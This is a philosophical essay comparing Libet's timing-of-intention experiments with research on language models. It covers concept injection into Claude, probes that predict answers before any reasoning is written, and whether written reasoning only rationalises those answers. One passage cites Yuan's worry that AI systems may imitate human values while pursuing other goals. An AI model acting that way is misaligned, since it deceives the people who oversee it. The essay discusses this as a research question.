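In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put concepts into Claude models' activations to test whether a model can report anything about its internal states. Lindsey found a direction for each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", then told a model that researchers might inject a thought, added one of the directions to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A report counted as a success only if the model said it had detected a thought before naming the word, and then named it correctly.

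In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) ran a larger test on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal computation in some runs but not in others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The study also included a probe and a model trained to report such changes.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 notices and names an injected concept, at the best settings | About 20% of trials |
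| Claude Opus 4.1 reports an injected thought when there is none | 0 of 100 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.1 answers "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" with no explanation of the test | 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept |
| Eight open models report whether their computation changed | AUC of 0.5007, or chance |
| A probe detects the change in two of these models | 75% and 95.8% accuracy, against 50% by guessing |
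| A model trained to report the change | Correct in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs |

Both experiments checked the reports against changes the researchers had made, which Libet could not do with W. In Ferrara's models, information about the change was present but didn't reach their answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, yet its stated confidence was lower when its computation had been altered, with an AUC of 0.647. Training can evidently connect this information to the answers.

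It isn't clear why Claude succeeded when the open models failed, because the models, the changes and the questions all differed. Lindsey checked that injecting concepts did not just make Claude answer yes to unrelated questions. But Ferrara cites other research in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change in their activations from a change in their prompt. The models may sometimes detect only that something is odd.

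The wording of the question matters for people too. Gavenas and colleagues think people may be able to detect the process behind the readiness potential when an experimenter asks, even though the potential doesn't mark the start of a conscious intention. Similarly, Claude detected injected concepts much more often when the prompt specified what to look for.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on conscious will. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that it was an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say it had meant to, and it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

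This looks very much like the I Spy experiment, and it fits Wegner's theory. His priority condition requires the thought to come before the word, and injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. His consistency condition requires the thought to fit the word, and injecting an unrelated concept worked less well.

Lindsey takes the result as evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word. If so, its report depends on an internal state, which *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers necessary for real introspection. But the report was wrong, since Lindsey had put the word there. A report that depends on an internal state may still be wrong about what caused an act.

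In these experiments, no one asked the models when they had decided. To get a model's equivalent of W, researchers could ask it after each answer which sentence of its reasoning had settled the answer, and compare its reply with the commitment point. They should also put the question to a second model that sees only the text, because the first might just reread its reasoning and guess. They could then change the first model's answer at a known sentence and see whether its reported time moved. This would check the accuracy of the model's reports, as Libet tried to check the accuracy of W with pulses on the hand.

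### Who has made the comparison?

Few authors have directly compared Libet's work with language models. Laserson's *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?* moves from Lindsey's experiment to the neuroscientist Newsome's recent interest in free will and Libet's legacy. Laserson notes that Claude detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time and described them in almost sensory language, but that the researchers could not verify any feeling. Comparing Libet's participants with Claude in this way makes more sense than comparing W with written reasoning, because the participants and Claude were both reporting on internal events.

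Yuan's *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* discusses Libet, Schurger and Maoz before turning to AI. Yuan argues that researchers who try to detect the "intentions" of AI agents are working on a new version of the free will problem. The worry is that systems may imitate human values while pursuing other goals. Yuan compares this to having the outward signs of free will without the inner reality, but doesn't compare the readiness potential with early answers in models.

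*Large Language Models Live in Time* compares interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, with neurochronometry, the study of when mental processes happen in the brain. This comparison of methods is useful even if the events themselves aren't alike. Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether a model thinks before or after it decides, but they don't cite Libet.

### What depends on whether models are conscious

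Nobody knows whether language models are conscious, but much of the comparison doesn't depend on it. Researchers can test whether a probe predicts a model's answer, whether rewriting the model's reasoning changes that answer, and whether the model's reports match its activations, all without knowing whether it experiences anything. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also separates free will from sentience, and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an intentional agent.

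The comparison with W depends on consciousness. Libet used people's reports as evidence of when they had an experience. If models have no experiences, a model could still misreport when it settled on an answer, but it would have no awareness that could lag behind its decision. Similarly, a model that wrongly claims to have meant "bread" has made a false statement, but only a conscious model could also have an illusory feeling of having willed the word.

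Even if models are conscious, their experience may not match their written reasoning. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when it becomes available to many specialised processes in the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on research that found something similar inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers call it the J-space, and it emerged during training without anyone building it in. Dehaene and Naccache call this work a landmark in consciousness research, but they also examine how the model's workspace differs from the human one.

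*J-Space*, an article about the same work, says that researchers who claim to have found an internal representation need a way to identify it, evidence that it affects what the model does, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts. Meeting these standards wouldn't show that the model is conscious. But if consciousness depends on a workspace, the workspace's contents would be a better counterpart to a person's conscious thoughts than the written reasoning is. A model could then settle on an answer before writing anything and still have consciously considered the question first.

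## What would have to be true for these findings to threaten free choice?

An early signal threatens free choice only if what comes after it doesn't affect the choice (inertness) and a choice can't be free unless what comes later affects it (relevance). Philosophers disagree about relevance, so a result that would refute one view of free will may not affect another.

### Causing deliberation and bypassing it

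Even if brain activity starts first, what comes afterwards can still matter. If we push the first of ten dominoes in a row, they all fall. The seventh falls because of the first, but it is still necessary, because without it the tenth would stay standing.

Suppose a red domino stands beside the row, where the sixth knocks it over as it falls, and the red one touches nothing else. It falls at the same time as the seventh, and also because of the first, but the tenth would fall without it. We can't tell from the timing which of the two the tenth depends on. To find out, we have to remove each one and see whether the tenth still falls.

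Nahmias (2011), in *Is Neuroscience the Death of Free Will?*, uses "bypassing" for the possibility that our actions have causes that don't involve our conscious deliberation. He imagines deciding whether to give $1,000 to charity or buy a television, and supposes that brain processes carry out all of his conscious reasoning. To show that his brain bypasses this reasoning, neuroscientists would have to show that those processes have no effect on what he does. Finding earlier brain activity isn't enough, because deliberation that does affect our actions must have causes too.

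Determinism doesn't imply bypassing either. In Marshall's interview *Questioning Willusionism*, Nahmias contrasts determinism with fatalism, according to which Oedipus will sleep with his mother whatever he does to avoid it. If determinism is true, what happens still depends on what people do.

In Scientific American's *Why We Have Free Will*, Nahmias says it is very unlikely that conscious reasoning has no effect on behaviour. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, so he thinks evolution should have weeded out elaborate thinking that didn't affect what we do. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that conscious reasoning does nothing at all. But it might be useful in another way, such as helping us explain ourselves to other people, without influencing the choice it is about.

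Removing a domino can also mislead us. If a second row leads to the tenth domino, the tenth will fall without the seventh, even though the seventh would have been enough to topple it. Written reasoning may sometimes be like the seventh domino. Cox and colleagues could usually remove a model's reasoning without changing its answer, but on the Anachronisms task, reasoning for the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers. So a test for whether deliberation is bypassed should change its content as well as remove it.

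In *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, Nahmias responds to the worry that an earlier cause might matter more than deliberation, even if deliberation has some effect. He uses a theory on which X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else, would change Y. He then compares causes by how much difference they make and by how well their influence holds up in other circumstances. Romeo's desire to kiss Juliet does well on both counts. If he wanted to kiss Rosaline instead, he would end up somewhere else, and if someone put a wall in his way, he would climb it.

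Suppose Maria takes a job because she wants a challenge. On this theory, that goal may be a stronger cause of her choice than any single event in her distant past, even if determinism is true. But if the interviewer's tone of voice influenced her more, and she would not have accepted that influence had she known about it, Nahmias would call her choice unfree. Brain research could therefore count against free will on this view, but only by showing which causes make the most difference.

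Most people seem to worry less about prediction than about bypassing, where people's reasons have no effect on what they do. Nahmias and two colleagues told students about a woman called Jill, whose brain scanner lets neuroscientists predict everything she does, even when she tries to trick them. In one version, 87% said Jill still had free will. Those who thought the technology would threaten free will also tended to say that it would bypass people's reasons. These opinions count against the assumption that the ordinary idea of free will rules out prediction, though they can't settle what freedom requires.

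### What compatibilists require

A compatibilist needs conscious deliberation to influence what people do, but it needn't do so in the last half second before they act. In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims), László Bernáth gives the example of a footballer who consciously decides to try to deflect the ball after a free kick. Her body may start moving before she is aware of starting the movement, but her decision still explains it. In *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019) similarly argue that an intention can play an active role without triggering the movement. Pockett (2013) thinks that whether neuroscience has shown free will doesn't exist depends entirely on how we define it, and in particular on whether the definition requires people to initiate their actions consciously. According to Bernáth, most philosophical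 theories don't require this.

In *Scientific Challenges to Free Will*, Nahmias thinks free will could survive even if every conscious intention to move right now came too late to affect the movement, as long as earlier deliberation and planning still shaped what people did. He is more worried by research in which people act on gut reactions or unnoticed influences and make up their reasons afterwards. He accepts that we would have no free will if all deliberation were like that, but he expects the problem to be limited. By this standard, Libet studied the wrong part of an action, because he timed the intention to move right now and not the earlier deliberation. The language model studies are more relevant, since they test whether reasoning contributes to an answer or only rationalises it.

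Daniel Dennett, another compatibilist, questions whether a decision happens at a single instant. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that the observer's point of view is spread over a large part of the brain. We can normally order events by when they reach an observer, but this fails over very short intervals because there is no single place in the brain for them to reach. Dennett thinks decisions are spread out in the same way. On this view, the brain activity before Maria reports deciding may be part of her deciding rather than something that happened to her beforehand.

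This is a plausible reply to Libet's gap of a third of a second, but a much weaker one to the seven-second gap reported by Soon and colleagues. It is also incomplete, because Maria's brain produces her hiccups too, and she doesn't decide to hiccup. A compatibilist has to say which brain processes count as her deciding.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential answer in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. Responding to reasons has two parts:

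- **Receptivity:** the process recognises reasons in a pattern that makes sense. If Maria would stop reading to take a call from a friend in trouble, she should also see a reason to stop for a friend in worse trouble.
- **Reactivity:** in at least some situation where there is good reason to act differently, the same process would lead her to do so. This is a low bar. If Maria would put the novel down for a fire but for nothing less, she passes.

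Unlike Fischer and Ravizza, the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether someone could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. He says that murderers were free only if they could have resisted with their brains, and everything else, in precisely the same state. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, replies that this is the wrong way to test an ability. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour may be able to do 80, but only if the driver presses harder on the accelerator. To find out, we have to change the conditions rather than rerun the same moment.

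To refute this kind of compatibilism, early brain activity would have to fix what people do regardless of their reasons. Suppose a scan on Monday shows that Maria will accept a job. On Tuesday she learns that the company is bankrupt, but the brain activity doesn't change. She accepts the job anyway and then gives a reason for her choice. If most important choices turned out like this, we would have to conclude that deliberation had little effect on them.

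No experiment has found anything close to this, and everyday experience is evidence against it. Nahmias points out in the Scientific American article that drivers react to sudden dangers in much less than four seconds, so brain activity four seconds earlier can't generally have settled what they would do. It could have settled what they would do if nothing changed, but people who drop a plan when they see a child in the road are still responding to reasons.

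Accurate prediction alone wouldn't refute compatibilism either. Suppose a scanner could predict Maria's choice of job perfectly, ten seconds ahead, by detecting how she was weighing the salary against the commute. Its success would depend on her responding to reasons.

### Which libertarian views are exposed?

Libertarians about free will need some choices to be undetermined, and the length of Libet's gap doesn't show whether any are. An undetermined event could have started the readiness potential (RP), or occurred after it began and settled whether the person moved. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues found that people could still cancel a movement well after the RP had started. In Feltz and colleagues' collection, Mele uses that result against a sceptical argument that depends on people having already passed the point of no return when they decided.

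Determinism also requires that the same conditions always lead to the same result. Predictions with 60% accuracy don't come close to showing this, and even a perfect score in an experiment might not be enough. A classifier that is wrong 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of making 100 correct predictions in a row. As Nahmias notes, "near-enough" determinism doesn't support the usual arguments against free will, which require determinism without exceptions.

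Bernáth asks whether experiments like Libet's could refute libertarianism even in principle. The philosopher Marcelo Fischborn thinks they could, by finding laws of the form "whenever this pattern of activity occurs in someone's brain, that person will press the left button". Adina Roskies and Nahmias object that libertarians' arguments are about determinism in the whole universe, not in one part of the brain. Bernáth sides with Fischborn, at least for most libertarians, because they need an event that is both undetermined and under the person's control. Otherwise the outcome would be luck, and the moment of choice is the most natural place to look for such an event.

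But libertarians disagree about which choices have to be undetermined, so the same result would not refute all of them.

| Libertarian view | What has to be undetermined | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view, held by most libertarians | Every normal conscious decision about what to do | Perfect early prediction of arbitrary choices, such as which button to press |
| Robert Kane | Decisions between options that each strongly attract the person, or in which the person struggles to keep to an intention | Perfect early prediction of hard choices that matter |
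| C. A. Campbell | Only decisions under moral temptation | Perfect early prediction of those decisions |
| Laura Ekstrom | Decisions about what is good may be enough | No experiment that looks only at decisions about what to do |

In the donation experiment, researchers studied the kind of hard choice Kane cares about, but they looked for a readiness potential and did not try to predict early on which cause people would pick. Campbell's view may be impossible to test in this way. People who know a scanner is recording them are likely to behave well, and they would have to face the same temptation dozens of times. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers offer large rewards for doing wrong.

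*Why There Are No Good Arguments for Determinism* describes a type of choice that fits a view like Kane's. In a "torn decision", a person's reasons leave two or more options tied for best, and the person just picks one. If Maria has to answer a job offer by five o'clock and still feels completely torn, an undetermined event could settle her choice without overriding her reasons. Choosing between two identical buttons is different, because nothing attracts her to either.

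Libertarians can protect their view from experiments by counting fewer choices as free, but this weakens a common reason for believing in free choice. According to Bernáth, many libertarians take the feeling that a choice is open as their best evidence that it really is. Arbitrary choices also feel open, so if Kane or Campbell says that such choices may be determined, that feeling is no longer a reliable guide, and they need another reason to believe that the important choices are undetermined.

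### Sceptics with and without Libet

Some free will sceptics rely on the brain experiments. In *The "free will" experiment*, a 2010 post on his website Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that the study by Soon and colleagues didn't prove the absence of free will but should give us pause. He has since written that none of our choices results from a free and conscious decision. Harris argues that if a scanner detected people's choices seconds before they were aware of them, this would challenge their status as conscious agents.

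This argument depends on inertness, which neither the brain recordings nor Wegner's illusions establish. Coyne also describes free will as a power to free the workings of our brains from the laws of physics. If that is what free will means, Libet's experiment is irrelevant, because any good evidence that thinking is a physical process would rule out free will.

Derk Pereboom's scepticism doesn't depend on these experiments. His best-known argument is about a man called Plum, who kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists control Plum's thinking by radio, but he still responds to reasons and meets the other conditions compatibilists set. In the second, they program him at the start of his life, and in the third, his community trains him strictly as a child. In the last, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible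 in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last case either.

Pereboom doesn't deny that deliberation affects what people do. His argument would be just as strong if people became aware of their decisions a second before the readiness potential began.

Nahmias replies that in the first case, the strongest cause of Plum's decision is outside him. The neuroscientists want him to kill and would adjust their methods to get that result in many different circumstances. In an ordinary deterministic world, nothing outside Plum plays this role. But this difference may not be the one that matters, because Plum would hardly seem more responsible if a machine that nobody had designed sent the same radio signals by accident.

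De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, describes another kind of reply that also relies on bypassing, but in a different sense of the word. On this reply, brain surgery is a problem because it gives people new values without going through their own ability to examine and revise them. Measuring when a brain signal starts won't resolve this dispute, which is about how people come to have their values and reasons.

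### Does an early answer respond to reasons?

Dennett says that nobody could replay exactly the same conditions to see whether a person chooses differently. Researchers can do this with a language model, but variation between runs wouldn't show that the answer depends on reasons, because a program that picked answers at random would vary too.

A better test is to change the reasons in the prompt and see whether the early answer changes too. Suppose someone in Leeds asks a model with access to a weather tool whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. Researchers train a probe on other requests to predict whether the model will call a tool. They then write five versions of this request and read the probe at the end of each prompt, before the model writes any reasoning. The table gives invented probabilities of a tool call for three models.

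| Version of the prompt | Good reason to call the tool? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | Yes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| The tool covers past weather only | No | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| The user has pasted in tomorrow's forecast | No | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| The user has pasted in last week's forecast | Yes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| The user is in York, not Leeds | Yes | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

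In Model A, the early signal responds to reasons. It averages 0.92 when there is good reason to call the tool and 0.15 when there isn't, a difference of 0.77. In Model B the difference is only 0.03, as if any question about the weather set off a tool call. In Model C it is 0.16. Model C's signal drops whenever the user pastes in a forecast, even an old one that is useless, so it responds to how the prompt looks rather than to what the user needs. The test includes the old forecast to detect this.

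The researchers should also check the model's final choice. If Model B's early signal always favours a tool call, but the model makes the right choice after writing out its reasoning, then the reasoning is what responds to the user's situation. It would be essential to the choice despite the strong early leaning. It would be worrying if the early signal stayed the same when there were good reasons against it, and the model then used its reasoning to justify the same choice.

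If Model A also makes the right choices, its early signal is no threat, because the model may have taken the reasons into account without writing them down. But the probe might have detected only the forecast in the prompt, not a change in what the model was about to do. To check, the researchers could make the model choose before it writes any reasoning and see whether those choices shift in the same way.

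Some existing results come close to this test. When Sarfati and colleagues added or removed news articles, their probes' readings usually moved in the same direction as the model's stated confidence, so the early signal responds to evidence, but they did not test whether each change was the right size for the evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues found something more like Model B. Swapping the river and the salt flat in a question should reverse the answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both versions.

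Steering can't replace this test, because it is much like sending Plum a radio signal. It shows that researchers can override a model's response to reasons, but not that the model ignores reasons when it isn't being steered.

### Keshet on sampling and commitment

Passing the test wouldn't make a model a free or responsible agent. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires commitment. When Maria promises to return a book, she understands that she has taken on a commitment, and if she breaks it, she can later admit that she did. Keshet thinks this requires that her thoughts mean something to her, not just to people who interpret her, and that she can regard her actions as her own. On Keshet's view, this kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility, and language models don't have it. Keshet argues that picking the next token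 at random isn't a choice, and that written reasoning is only more text produced in the same way.

Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing. But sampling did not select an answer that a probe can predict before the software has sampled any tokens and that the model gives in nearly every run. Whatever selected it was already present in the model's activations. We have to examine those activations to decide whether it resembles a choice, and the randomness of the output is no longer an objection to calling it one.

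Keshet also argues that models fail even compatibilist standards, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they don't evaluate reasons. But a system governed by statistical correlations may also evaluate reasons. We can describe Maria's brain as a network of firing neurons without denying that she weighs up job offers. If a model's early answers tracked the relevant considerations across many varied tests like the umbrella test, that would be evidence of receptivity in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. Keshet could reply that the model still doesn't recognise those considerations as reasons, just as a thermostat responds to the temperature without having any view about it.

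Early answers do not support the claim that models commit to anything. The "commitment point" in forced answering is only the place where a model's answer stops changing, and a model can reach it without standing by that answer. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence that gave no reason often changed a move the model had strongly favoured. Keshet makes a similar complaint about moral questions, where a model may say people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two.

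A model that defended its answer against bare assertions, gave it up for good reasons and admitted its earlier mistakes would behave more like someone with a commitment. Keshet could still say that none of this meant anything to the model, and no probe result would refute that. Keshet's argument doesn't depend on the timing of the answer, since it would apply equally to a model that settled on every answer in the last sentence of its reasoning.
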